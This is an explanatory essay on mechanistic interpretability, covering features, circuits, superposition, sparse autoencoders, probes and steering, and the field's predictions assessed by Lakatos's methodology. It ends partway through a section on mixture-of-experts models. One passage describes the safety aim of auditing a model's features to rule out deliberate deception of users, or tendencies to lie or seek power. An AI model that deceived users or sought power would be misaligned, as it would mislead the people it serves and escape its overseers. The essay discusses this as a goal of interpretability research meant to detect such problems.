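# Mechanistic interpretability judged by its confirmed and failed predictions

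## What mechanistic interpretability claims about neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Programmers don't choose the weights themselves but use a training procedure that adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are good enough. Developers therefore know how they trained a network, but not what procedure the finished weights carry out. Researchers often compare their work to reverse engineering compiled software into readable source code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for success: people understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms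 to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that Chris Olah, who led much of the early work, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of a network's inner workings from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's answer. The paper lists four current meanings of the term. The strictest covers only explanations that identify causal mechanisms inside the network, and the loosest covers any research on AI interpretability. The strict sense is the one that makes the field's claims testable, because a causal explanation implies a prediction about what will happen when the mechanism changes.

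### Neurons, activations and directions

A network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer consists of simple units called neurons, and each neuron produces a number called its activation. A typical neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero, a step called ReLU. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has one activation per token.

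Suppose a layer has three neurons whose activations for some input are 2, 0 and 1. The list (2, 0, 1) is the layer's activation vector, a point in a three-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. If a neuron in the next layer has weights of 1, −2 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, its activation is 2 + 0 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5.

A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons. For example, (0.6, 0, 0.8) is a direction, written as a vector of length 1. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives how far the activation vector (2, 0, 1) extends along it: 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. A single neuron is a direction too. The first neuron is (1, 0, 0), and the same calculation gives that neuron's own activation. So a concept that corresponds to a direction may involve one neuron or many. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, but the arithmetic is the same. Transformers,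 the type of network behind current language models, also carry a vector called the residual stream from layer to layer, and each layer adds to it. Little in the design singles out the individual coordinates of that vector, so researchers who study it look for directions from the start.

### The three claims of "Zoom In"

The field's founding claims appeared in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, March 2020), which reported on thousands of hours spent examining neurons, mostly in the image classifier InceptionV1. The first claim is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that researchers can study and understand them rigorously. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a particular angle or a floppy ear.

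The second claim is that features and the weights connecting them form circuits, which researchers can also study and understand. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars using weights that favour windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Someone who knows what the earlier neurons detect can read this rule from the weights. The third claim, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

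Olah and colleagues called the claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them with three that the physiologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann held that the cell is the basic unit of living things, and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms. Both ideas survive in modern biology. His third claim, that cells form freely, much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues used the comparison to defend stating a strong version of an idea that might turn out false.

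"Zoom In" offered only anecdotal evidence for universality, a couple of low-level features such as curve detectors that recurred in several image networks. It said that the failure of this claim would not be "completely fatal" to research on circuits, unlike the failure of the first two, but would change what kind of research made sense. If universality held in its strongest form, researchers might compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it mostly failed, they would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society.

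The claim about circuits came with a test, which is that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when someone edits its weights. The claim about features is harder to test, partly because Olah and colleagues meant all three claims as advice on how to study networks as well as statements of fact, and an experiment cannot refute advice as it can a statement of fact. The meaning of "feature" was also unsettled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and did not commit to any. They also noted that whether a network represents its features as directions depends on what one takes the features to be. Someone defending the claim can therefore respond to a counterexample by changing what counts as a feature. In one case, a group found features that did not seem to correspond to directions, and Neel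 Nanda, another interpretability researcher, then found a different interpretation of the same network under which they did. To tell whether such a reply is a discovery or an evasion, researchers can check whether the new interpretation predicts anything further.

### Why single neurons were not enough

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If every neuron were monosemantic, responding to only one feature, a researcher could label the neurons and read circuits off the weights between them. Polysemantic neurons interfere with this because the weight between two neurons is a single number. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, that number covers 25 possible pairings of meanings, and a researcher can't tell from it which of them the network relies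 on.

The proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so a layer with thousands of neurons could hold far more features than neurons. The overlap causes interference, since an active feature also registers faintly along the directions of others. Interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because then few are active at once. On this account, a polysemantic neuron is an axis on which several feature directions have a large component. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) calls superposition one potential cause of polysemantic neurons and argues that training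 can produce them without it.

### Sparse autoencoders, and why a latent is not a feature

If superposition hides a network's features, researchers can try to recover their directions from the activations. To do this, they train a small second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and leave the original unchanged. The SAE learns a dictionary of directions, called latents, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. The dictionary usually has many more latents than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues used dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons.

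An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes how active each latent is:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Here E is a table of learned weights, b and c are lists of learned constants, and f is a list with one number, zero or positive, for each latent. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the dictionary D, whose columns are the directions of the latents, each of length 1:

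x̂ = Df + b

Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss as small as possible, averaged over a very large collection of activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second adds up the activations of all m latents, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ makes the description sparser but less accurate. The penalty also shrinks the activations that remain nonzero, which later designs avoid in various ways. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes versions that learn a threshold for each latent (JumpReLU) or keep a fixed number of latents per input (TopK).

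The loss has no term for whether a dictionary matches the network's own features. Take the vector (2, 0, 1) again and set the constants in b to zero. A dictionary that contains the three single-neuron directions can rebuild the vector exactly, with activations of 2 and 1. So can a dictionary that contains (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.8, 0, −0.6), again with activations of 2 and 1. The loss is 3λ for both, though they describe the vector differently. A dictionary with an entry that points along (2, 0, 1) has a lower loss, because it needs only a single activation of about 2.24. Over many vectors, some dictionaries will have a lower loss than others, but this reflects how economically they describe the vectors. Sharkey and colleagues point out that, in the limit, a dictionary that is large and sparse enough just assigns one latent to each data point.

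In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) distinguish a latent, which is a learned component of an SAE trained on a model's activations, from a feature, which is a property of the model that a latent may capture. Comparing latents also requires care, because the same paper proves that even when SAEs reconstruct perfectly, two latents can have the same direction but never be active together, or have perpendicular directions but always be active together.

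Much of the literature blurs the distinction between an SAE's latents and the model's features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), for instance, calls the units of its SAEs "features", which makes a count of dictionary entries look like a count of things found in the model. Bricken and colleagues used the word in the same way, but left open whether models are composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) states that without a known ground truth, nobody can verify whether latents are genuine features or geometric artifacts of the reconstruction. Indirect evidence is still possible, because this kind of SAE training does not use the effect of a latent's direction on the network's output, so that effect can serve as an independent check.

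### Probes and steering

Linear probes are a simpler tool used throughout the field. A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect a property they have already labelled, such as whether a sentence is true. It learns one weight for each coordinate of the activations, computes a weighted sum, and classifies the property as present if the sum exceeds a threshold. The weights define a direction, so a probe also ties a concept to a direction. But it can find only concepts that researchers have labelled, whereas an SAE needs no labels.

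A probe detects correlation, so the network may not use the information the probe finds. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of an image network that detects dog heads in one layer and snouts, fur and eyes in the layer before it. A probe on the earlier layer will combine those features into an accurate "dog detector", although the network has not yet formed a dog-head feature there. The probe is good enough for telling whether a picture contains a dog, but it could mislead someone studying the network's mechanism about which features that layer contains.

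Steering is an intervention in which researchers change a network's activations along a chosen direction while it runs and observe how its behaviour changes. The simplest method is to add a multiple of the direction. Adding 3 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) to (2, 0, 1) gives (3.8, 0, 3.4), which raises the reading along that direction from 2 to 5. The direction may come from a probe, an SAE or the average difference between two sets of examples. With an SAE, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change that the edited latents produce, D(f′ − f), where f′ is the edited list of activations. This preserves whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so its loss does not affect the result. A successful edit shows that the manipulation causes the change in behaviour, but researchers need separate evidence to show that the unedited network works through the same direction.

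### From a list of features to statements about safety

The hope behind much of this work was to be able to say that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive its users. Testing does not show this because, as Olah observes, machine learning usually measures average performance on familiar kinds of input, while the safety question concerns the worst case on unfamiliar ones. Elhage and colleagues proposed that a researcher with a complete list of a model's features could go through every unit of the computation and state that none of them does a certain thing. Because this statement would be about the network's parts, it would also cover inputs that nobody had tried.

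They had in mind a subtle claim, for example that no feature connected with deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits. They did not expect to show that a model has no feature for deception, because a model that represents the world will represent deception too, just as a truthful person knows what a lie is.

This plan draws on all three claims of *Zoom In*. If features are the units of computation, a list of them can cover everything the network does, and if they are directions, a search of the activations can find them. Researchers need circuits to establish what each feature contributes. Universality would mean they don't have to start over with every new model. Superposition is the obstacle, because it means that a list of neurons is not a list of features. SAEs became the leading candidate for producing the list of features. Olah described the plan as the "north star" of the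 research at the time, but he also called it vague and highly speculative, and added that the methods would have to scale to very large models.

The plan also requires the list to be complete. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the long-run aim as a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's researchers had by then found more than 30 million features (strictly, latents) in one medium-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the list was at most about 3 percent complete. A partial list can help someone find a problem that is on it, but it cannot show that a model is free of such problems.

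## How a research programme is judged by its predictions

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on a language model, finds a latent that is active on sarcastic sentences, and removes it, but the model still recognises sarcasm. The latent may be a poor match for the model's sarcasm feature, other latents may also contribute, or the model may have no such feature. The result shows that at least one of the researcher's assumptions is false, but not which one. In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about experiments in physics. Someone determined to defend a claim can therefore nearly always blame a different assumption.

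Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science at the London School of Economics, wanted to tell good defences of this kind from bad ones. "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes" (1970) criticised the views of two other philosophers, Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn. Popper held that scientists should state in advance what would refute their theory, and give it up if that happens. Lakatos thought this rule would have made scientists abandon most good theories early, because every theory faces some results it cannot explain, even when it is new. Kuhn held that scientists normally work within a shared framework and leave it only after a crisis, which Lakatos thought made a change of framework look like mob psychology. Lakatos proposed judging a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme, by how scientists revise it over time.

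### Hard core and protective belt

Lakatos's main example was Newton's physics. Its hard core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Astronomers also needed other assumptions to predict anything, such as the number of planets, their masses and the way the atmosphere bends light. Lakatos called these assumptions the protective belt. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, astronomers changed the belt. Lakatos called the rule against blaming the core the negative heuristic.

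The positive heuristic is a rough plan for building and improving the belt. Newton first worked out the orbit of a single point-like planet around a fixed sun. His third law requires the planet to pull on the sun too, so he let both move around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, gave the bodies size, and let the planets pull on one another. He knew that each early version was false, and he improved it without waiting for an observation to refute it. A programme with a good plan can therefore leave many anomalies for later.

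A revision to a research programme is theoretically progressive if it predicts some new fact while keeping the successes of the version it replaces. It is empirically progressive if observers then confirm some of what it predicts. A programme degenerates when its revisions only account for facts that others have already found. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier attributed irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to an unknown planet and calculated its position, and Johann Galle found Neptune within about one degree of it. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury's orbit also departed from Newtonian calculations. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades and never found it. Both revisions were theoretically progressive because they predicted where astronomers would find a new planet, but only the one for Uranus was empirically progressive. If Le Verrier had said that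 no instrument could detect Vulcan, his revision would not have been progressive in either sense.

Lakatos added that the revisions should grow out of the programme's own plan. Unrelated fixes may lead to successful new predictions, but those successes don't support the programme's core. Likewise, if an interpretability team succeeds with a tool that doesn't use features or circuits, that isn't evidence for features and circuits.

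### What makes a prediction new

In the simplest sense, a prediction is novel if nobody knew the fact when someone made the prediction. By this rule, general relativity earns no credit for one of its best-known successes, Einstein's 1915 account of Mercury's orbit, because Le Verrier had described the problem more than half a century earlier. Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, proposed a different test in 1973, under which a fact is novel for a theory if it was not part of the problem the theory's author set out to solve. John Worrall developed this idea into the rule that scientists who have used a fact to build a theory, for instance to set one of its adjustable numbers, cannot also count it as support.

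A common mistake in interpretability breaks the rule about use. A researcher may read the twenty texts on which a latent is most active, label the latent "sarcasm", and then present those texts as evidence for the label. Those texts cannot test the label, because the researcher used them to choose it. A real test would check whether the label fits texts the researcher has not read, or whether it predicts what happens when someone removes the latent.

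On Worrall's view, dates do not matter in themselves, but they matter in practice in mechanistic interpretability because the same team often chooses the network, trains the SAE, forms the hypothesis, runs the experiment and publishes everything on one day. Outsiders cannot see which results shaped the hypothesis, or how many hypotheses the team dropped. In the case of Mercury's orbit, historians can at least examine Einstein's letters and drafts. A prediction published before the experiment shows more easily that the result did not shape the hypothesis, because the result did not exist yet.

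### Three objections

Paul Feyerabend, a friend of Lakatos, complained in 1970 that these standards have no force without a time limit. A degenerating programme may recover, so nobody can call it irrational to stay with it. But if Lakatos set a deadline, he would condemn programmes that needed longer. One example, from Lakatos's own essay, is the chemist William Prout's suggestion in 1815 that the atomic weights of all elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was a counterexample, and Prout's followers said for decades that the chemists' samples were impure. They were right in a way they hadn't expected, because natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37. Francis Aston separated them in a mass spectrograph about a century after Prout's suggestion.

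The case resembles superposition, which also explains a messy measurement as a mixture of purer things. It shows that such an explanation can be correct, and that establishing it required a way to measure the components separately. Lakatos replied to Feyerabend that people may stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit its record, and that journals and funders may refuse to support it. This is a large concession, because his method then gives no rule for when to quit. It still allows a verdict on how a programme has done up to a given date, which is the only kind available for a field as young as mechanistic interpretability.

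Larry Laudan objected to the emphasis on new facts. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he argued that science progresses by solving problems, including old ones, and that philosophers should weigh the problems a tradition has solved against those it has left open or created. His open problems include conceptual ones, such as an unclear central term, which Lakatos's scheme tends to miss. For example, Anthropic's interpretability researchers wrote in *Circuits Updates — May 2023* that they did not really know what a "feature" is, although features were central to their agenda. Iwan Williams and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that philosophers should work with the field continuously on such concepts.

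Laudan's standard, which counts solved problems, needs a way to tell whether a problem has been solved. A large network has so many parts that someone who already knows its behaviour can usually find a few that seem to explain it. New predictions are the best protection against such explanations, so Laudan's standard works here only if combined with some of Lakatos's emphasis on prediction.

The remaining objection is that the field may be pursuing the wrong goal. Engineers and safety researchers want tools that work, which is a different standard from truth. Olah and colleagues drew this distinction in 2020. They observed that some researchers wanted to judge interpretability methods by benchmarks and others by user studies, and that such standards tend to measure whether a method is useful rather than whether it yields true statements. They proposed studying networks as a natural scientist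 studies an organism, by making claims that an experiment could refute.

False theories can be useful. Olah gave the example of the first combustion engines, whose developers, he said, believed in caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought heat was (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, November 2024). A true theory can also be useless for a job that something simpler does as well. So when an SAE loses to a linear probe at detecting some property, the loss counts directly against the SAE as a detector, but it counts against the theory behind the SAE only if that theory gave a reason to expect a win. Often it did, because a method that had found the network's own units should have had an advantage over one that had not.

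### The core of mechanistic interpretability

No one in the field has published an official hard core, and Lakatos thought that cores form slowly, by trial and error. The best way to identify the core is to look at what researchers say they could not do without and what they protect when an experiment goes badly. By that test, the core is the claim that trained networks contain features and circuits that people can understand. These are the two claims that *Zoom In* says the work could not do without.

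Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reach a similar central idea through philosophy. They define the field as the search for explanations of a network that identify its real causal mechanisms and that an experiment could refute. Matching the network's outputs is not enough. For example, two programs can sort the same list correctly, one by swapping neighbouring items and the other by splitting the list in half and merging the sorted halves. Someone who describes the wrong program will predict every output but be wrong about how it works. They call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer.

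This goal makes sense only if people can understand the network's real procedure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call that assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It states that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise, meaning when they succeed on data they were not trained on. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and argue that the project is intractable without it. It functions as a hard core because the failure of a particular explanation doesn't refute it, since a better explanation may always turn up.

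It is less clear whether the core also includes the claim that features are directions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the claim out and treat the view of features built into SAEs as one option among several. But in the 2024 interview Olah called it the "core hypothesis" and used its usual name, the linear representation hypothesis. On this view, a stronger activation along a direction means more of the same thing, and a network can combine concepts by adding their directions. A neuron would not fit this view if activations between 1 and 2 meant one thing and activations between 3 and 4 meant another.

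Other researchers had found features that seemed to occupy several dimensions instead of a single direction, but Olah said these still looked linear to him. He granted that the hypothesis might be wrong, but saw value in assuming it and pushing it as far as it would go, which he compared to Kuhn's account of normal science. Lakatos would have called this a negative heuristic, and would have asked whether "linear" still rules anything out if it covers features with several dimensions.

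The hypothesis that features correspond to directions has at least one success of the sort he valued. Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained a language model on moves in the board game Othello, and its features had not seemed to correspond to directions, since linear probes did poorly at telling black pieces from white ones. Nanda found that the probes worked well when used to identify the pieces belonging to the player about to move. Anthropic's researchers called this perhaps the strongest evidence yet for the hypothesis "from a Popperian perspective", because it had predicted something that the evidence at the time contradicted. Nanda's change of description was also a good repair by Lakatos's standard, since it came with a result that anyone could check. However, the result concerned one small model of a board game, and it supports the claim about directions much more than the claim that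 people can understand whatever a network does.

### The belt, and the awkward case of superposition

Universality belongs in the protective belt, because *Zoom In* accepted that the programme could continue if universality proved false. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) belong there too. In May 2023, before their first large study, Anthropic's researchers wrote that they hoped either to find superposition in real models or to make "a significant update against this decoding approach". They had thus said in advance that a failure would count against the method but not against the existence of features.

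The assumption that features are sparse is also in the belt, though more depends on it. Olah explained why with a result from mathematics called compressed sensing. Compressing a long list of numbers into a shorter one normally loses the original, but if the long list was mostly zeros, it is often possible to recover it with high probability. Sparsity therefore gives researchers reason to expect that an SAE could recover thousands of features from a few hundred activations. If a network's features were not sparse, they might still be understandable, but researchers could not recover them this way.

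Superposition is harder to classify as part of the core or the belt. *Zoom In* introduced it while describing a single circuit. In the layer after InceptionV1's car detector, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, which Olah and colleagues thought might save neurons for more important tasks. In this form, superposition is a belt assumption. It explains why many neurons have no single meaning even though the core claim is that the network is made of understandable features. If superposition proves wrong, researchers can look for another explanation of these neurons and keep the core.

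By 2024 Olah was also describing a much stronger version of the superposition hypothesis. The network that people can inspect might be a "shadow" of a far larger and sparser one, in which every neuron has one meaning, and this hidden network would be the real object of study. Someone who holds this view has made superposition part of the programme's core. The theory then predicts neurons with several meanings, and its defenders have to explain away the failure to recover the hidden network.

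Whether superposition belongs to the programme's core or its protective belt changes the verdict on the same evidence. Suppose that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) keep failing to find units that behave like a network's own features. If superposition is in the belt, a tool and perhaps an auxiliary hypothesis have failed, and researchers can replace them without discrediting the programme. If it is in the core, researchers must keep blaming the SAEs, and the programme degenerates further each time that explanation predicts nothing new. A critic can therefore make the programme look worse by placing superposition in the core, and a defender can make it look better by moving superposition to the belt after a bad result.

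Superposition belongs more fairly in the belt than in the core, because the claims of 2020 do not depend on it and neurons may have several meanings for other reasons. But if the programme's defenders treat superposition as only an auxiliary hypothesis, whose failure would not automatically count against the core, they cannot automatically credit the core with its successes either. The hope of listing all of a model's features for the sake of safety also depended on dealing with superposition, so failure to do so would be a serious practical loss even if the core survived.

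### Four questions to ask of each case

Under the test that *Zoom In* set for circuits, someone who understands one "should be able to predict what will change if you edit the weights". This test is strict because an edit creates a network that nobody has run before. It is also narrow, because statements about small circuits cover much less than statements about a whole model's behaviour. Olah and colleagues acknowledged this limit and hoped that researchers could eventually build the larger statements from the smaller ones.

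Many of the field's predictions are about something other than edited weights, such as whether a tool will detect deception or whether two networks will share a feature. Four questions apply to all of them:

1. Was the prediction on public record before anyone had the result?
2. Would people who reject the programme have predicted the same thing?
3. Did the explanation or method beat a baseline, meaning a simpler method or a random control?
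4. If researchers changed an assumption after a failure, did the change predict anything new, and was that prediction right?

A correct prediction supports a theory only to the extent that rival theories did not also predict it. Baselines provide a similar comparison within an experiment. If random directions steer a model as well as a chosen one does, the effect is real but does not depend on the choice of direction.

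### High-low frequency detectors in networks and in mice

One of the field's earliest predictions was about animal vision. *Zoom In* described neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a change from high to low spatial frequency, responding to fine detail on one side of their field of view and to smooth or blurred areas on the other. Olah and colleagues had not expected to find them. They wrote that it would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality if artificial networks could predict a feature that biologists did not yet know of but later found, and added in brackets that some neuroscientists had suggested these detectors as a candidate.

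*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert and colleagues, 2021) described these neurons in full the following January. One early layer of InceptionV1 has fifteen of them. Each prefers its own range of orientations, and together they cover the full circle. The weights showed that each detector combines a group of earlier neurons that respond to high frequencies with a group that respond to low ones, in a different spatial arrangement for each detector. The detectors mostly feed neurons that find the boundaries of objects. Schubert and colleagues found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, all about 30 percent of the way through the network. At the end of the paper, they guessed that natural vision might use frequency in the same way.

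The biological report came from a laboratory studying a different question: how much an image can change without weakening a neuron's response. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026, first version posted in March 2023), Ding, Tran and colleagues studied the first area of the mouse cortex that processes vision. They recorded thousands of neurons while mice looked at 5,100 photographs, and trained an artificial network to predict the responses. For each neuron, they used the network to generate 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible but should all excite the neuron strongly. They then showed the images to the same mice. On average, the images produced 75 percent of the response to the neuron's single best image, compared with the 85 percent the network predicted.

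Many of the neurons had a receptive field with two parts. One part responded best to a fixed pattern, and the other responded to any piece of a preferred texture, wherever the piece came from. In about 77 percent of neurons, the texture part preferred higher frequencies than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues also filled the objects and backgrounds of images with stripes and tested these images on the model. It predicted that 99 percent of the neurons would respond most to an image containing a boundary, very often one where the width of the stripes changed. In the paper's discussion section, they remarked that the cells closely parallel high-low frequency detectors.

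The suggestion was on record three years before the first version of the mouse study, and Schubert and colleagues had not used mouse data to describe the detectors, so it was novel in both senses. But it was only a remark about a "candidate" and did not specify a species, a brain area or a number of cells, so a null result in mice would hardly have counted against it. The two groups were also not completely separate, since Sophia Sanborn, whom Olah and colleagues thanked in 2020 for discussing links with neuroscience, co-wrote the 2026 paper.

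Rival approaches would have made part of the same prediction. The textbook account of this brain area would not have made it, because most of the standard model cells that Ding and colleagues simulated preferred plain stripes without a boundary. But psychologists had known since the 1980s that people use spatial frequency to tell an object from its background, and that they often see the finer-grained region as the object. Someone who had never heard of circuits could have guessed from this that some neurons do the same. A person could also believe that brains and artificial networks find similar solutions while doubting that people can understand most of what either contains.

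The evidence is weakest on baselines. Ding and colleagues had good controls for their own claim that a neuron's receptive field divides into a fixed part and a texture part. Images with both parts produced 86 percent of the response to the original set, while images that treated the whole field as one texture produced only 31 percent. But these controls don't test the likeness to InceptionV1, which rests on a verbal comparison. A direct test would measure whether InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors predict the mouse neurons' responses better than other neurons in the same layer do.

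The likeness may also be only partial. In InceptionV1, both sides of a detector draw on neurons that respond to a general range of frequencies, whereas in the mouse cells one side responds to a particular pattern. When Ding and colleagues tried a description in which both sides responded to a texture, which seems closer to the artificial detectors, it fitted the mouse cells less well. They had suggested in the abstract of an earlier version, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), that universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems, but they left this out of the published abstract.

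No prediction had failed, so there is no repair to judge. The result modestly supports universality but gives almost no support to the core, which would have survived if mice had no such cells. A stricter prediction is now possible. If circuits are universal as well as features, the mouse cells should receive their input from separate groups of high-frequency and low-frequency neurons, as the detectors in InceptionV1 do. Ding and colleagues already work with a map of the connections between neurons in this part of the mouse brain. As more of the map becomes available, they expect to use it to study how a cell's inputs produce its two-part receptive field.

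## Superposition: what the toy model predicted for real networks

Nobody has a list of a real model's features, so it is hard to check whether the model represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial data, with features they had defined themselves, and examining how the networks stored those features.

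### How the toy model works

Each input is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance, I. The set-up assumes that real features are rare, that they outnumber the neurons, and that some matter more than others.

The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

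h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights, and its column Wᵢ is the direction that feature i has in the smaller space. Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, so the network reads feature i by measuring how far h extends along Wᵢ. The list b holds one learned constant per feature. For a single feature, the calculation is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

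where the sum runs over all the other features j. The first term is the feature's own signal, and the sum is interference from the others. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared errors, weighted by importance:

loss = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Elhage and colleagues first gave the network five features and two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it kept four features in two antipodal pairs, with the two directions in each pair pointing opposite ways. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

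"Toy Models of Superposition" also reports a control in which the same network was trained without the final ReLU. That network never used superposition at any sparsity and always kept only the m most important features. The ReLU matters because when only one feature of an antipodal pair is active, the other's output is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero, so the interference adds no error.

### The pentagon, worked through

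Suppose all five features are equally important and each is either 0 or 1. Their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart, each with a squared length of 1.447. The dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ is then 1.447 × cos 72° = 0.447 for neighbouring directions and 1.447 × cos 144° = −1.171 for the others. Each constant in b is −0.447.

If only feature 1 is active, its own output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Its two neighbours read 0.447 − 0.447 = 0, and the ReLU sets the remaining two to zero. The network has recovered five possible features exactly from two numbers. With two features active, it makes mistakes:

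| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, features 1 and 3 each get 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, so both outputs are zero. Feature 2 lies between them and gets 0.447 from each. Subtracting the constant leaves it with an output of 0.447, even though it is absent.

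The pentagon is worth using only if these mistakes are rare. The alternative is to store two features perfectly and always guess the average for the other three. If each feature is absent 90 percent of the time, two or more are active together on only about 8 percent of inputs, and the average squared error is about 0.11 for the pentagon and 0.27 for the alternative. If each feature is absent half the time, the pentagon's error rises to about 1.51 and the alternative's to 0.75.

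The example is tidier than a trained network. With these numbers, the output for a feature at 0.5 would be only about 0.28, and Elhage and colleagues drew their features' values from the whole range between 0 and 1. Their trained pentagons also had a negative constant and directions that were not exactly of length 1, but the constant was only slightly negative.

### From the toys to real networks

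Superposition does occur in toy models. Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can compute with overlapping features as well as store them. They trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute value of each of 100 inputs. The obvious method uses two neurons per input, so 40 neurons would handle only 20 inputs. When the inputs were sparse, the network handled more by using each neuron for several inputs.

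The toy model also showed a "phase change". With two features and one dimension, a network can ignore one feature, ignore the other, or store both in opposite directions. The best solution switched abruptly between these options as sparsity and importance varied. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated parts of the work before publication, though Redwood's team found that the boundaries between the options looked quite different with activation functions other than the toy model's ReLU.

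Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition to carry over, along with the mixture of neurons with one meaning and neurons with several. They thought a link to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a network, might carry over too. They were much less certain about the geometry, such as the pentagons and tetrahedrons, which they found almost "too elegant to be true". They were equally unsure about learning dynamics, including the sudden jumps that features made from one arrangement to another during training.

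"Toy Models of Superposition" supported its claim that the toys resembled real networks mainly by showing that they agreed with known facts. Real networks have polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer as monosemantic ones, and InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are presumably rarer. These facts count for little as predictions, because the theory was meant to explain polysemantic neurons. The increase with depth is better evidence, since the toy model links polysemanticity to sparsity, but nobody had measured how sparse the features in those layers were. The theory's implications for other kinds of network and other behaviour provided better tests.

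### Mixture-of-experts models

In an ordinary, or dense, network, every neuron uses the same amount of computation whether or not it activates, so sharing one neuron among several rare features saves computation compared with giving each feature its own. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model divides a layer's neurons into blocks called experts, and a router selects a few experts for each token. The unselected experts use no computation, so there is less to gain from sharing neurons among features. Elhage and colleagues concluded in 2022 that "we should expect MoE models to have less superposition".

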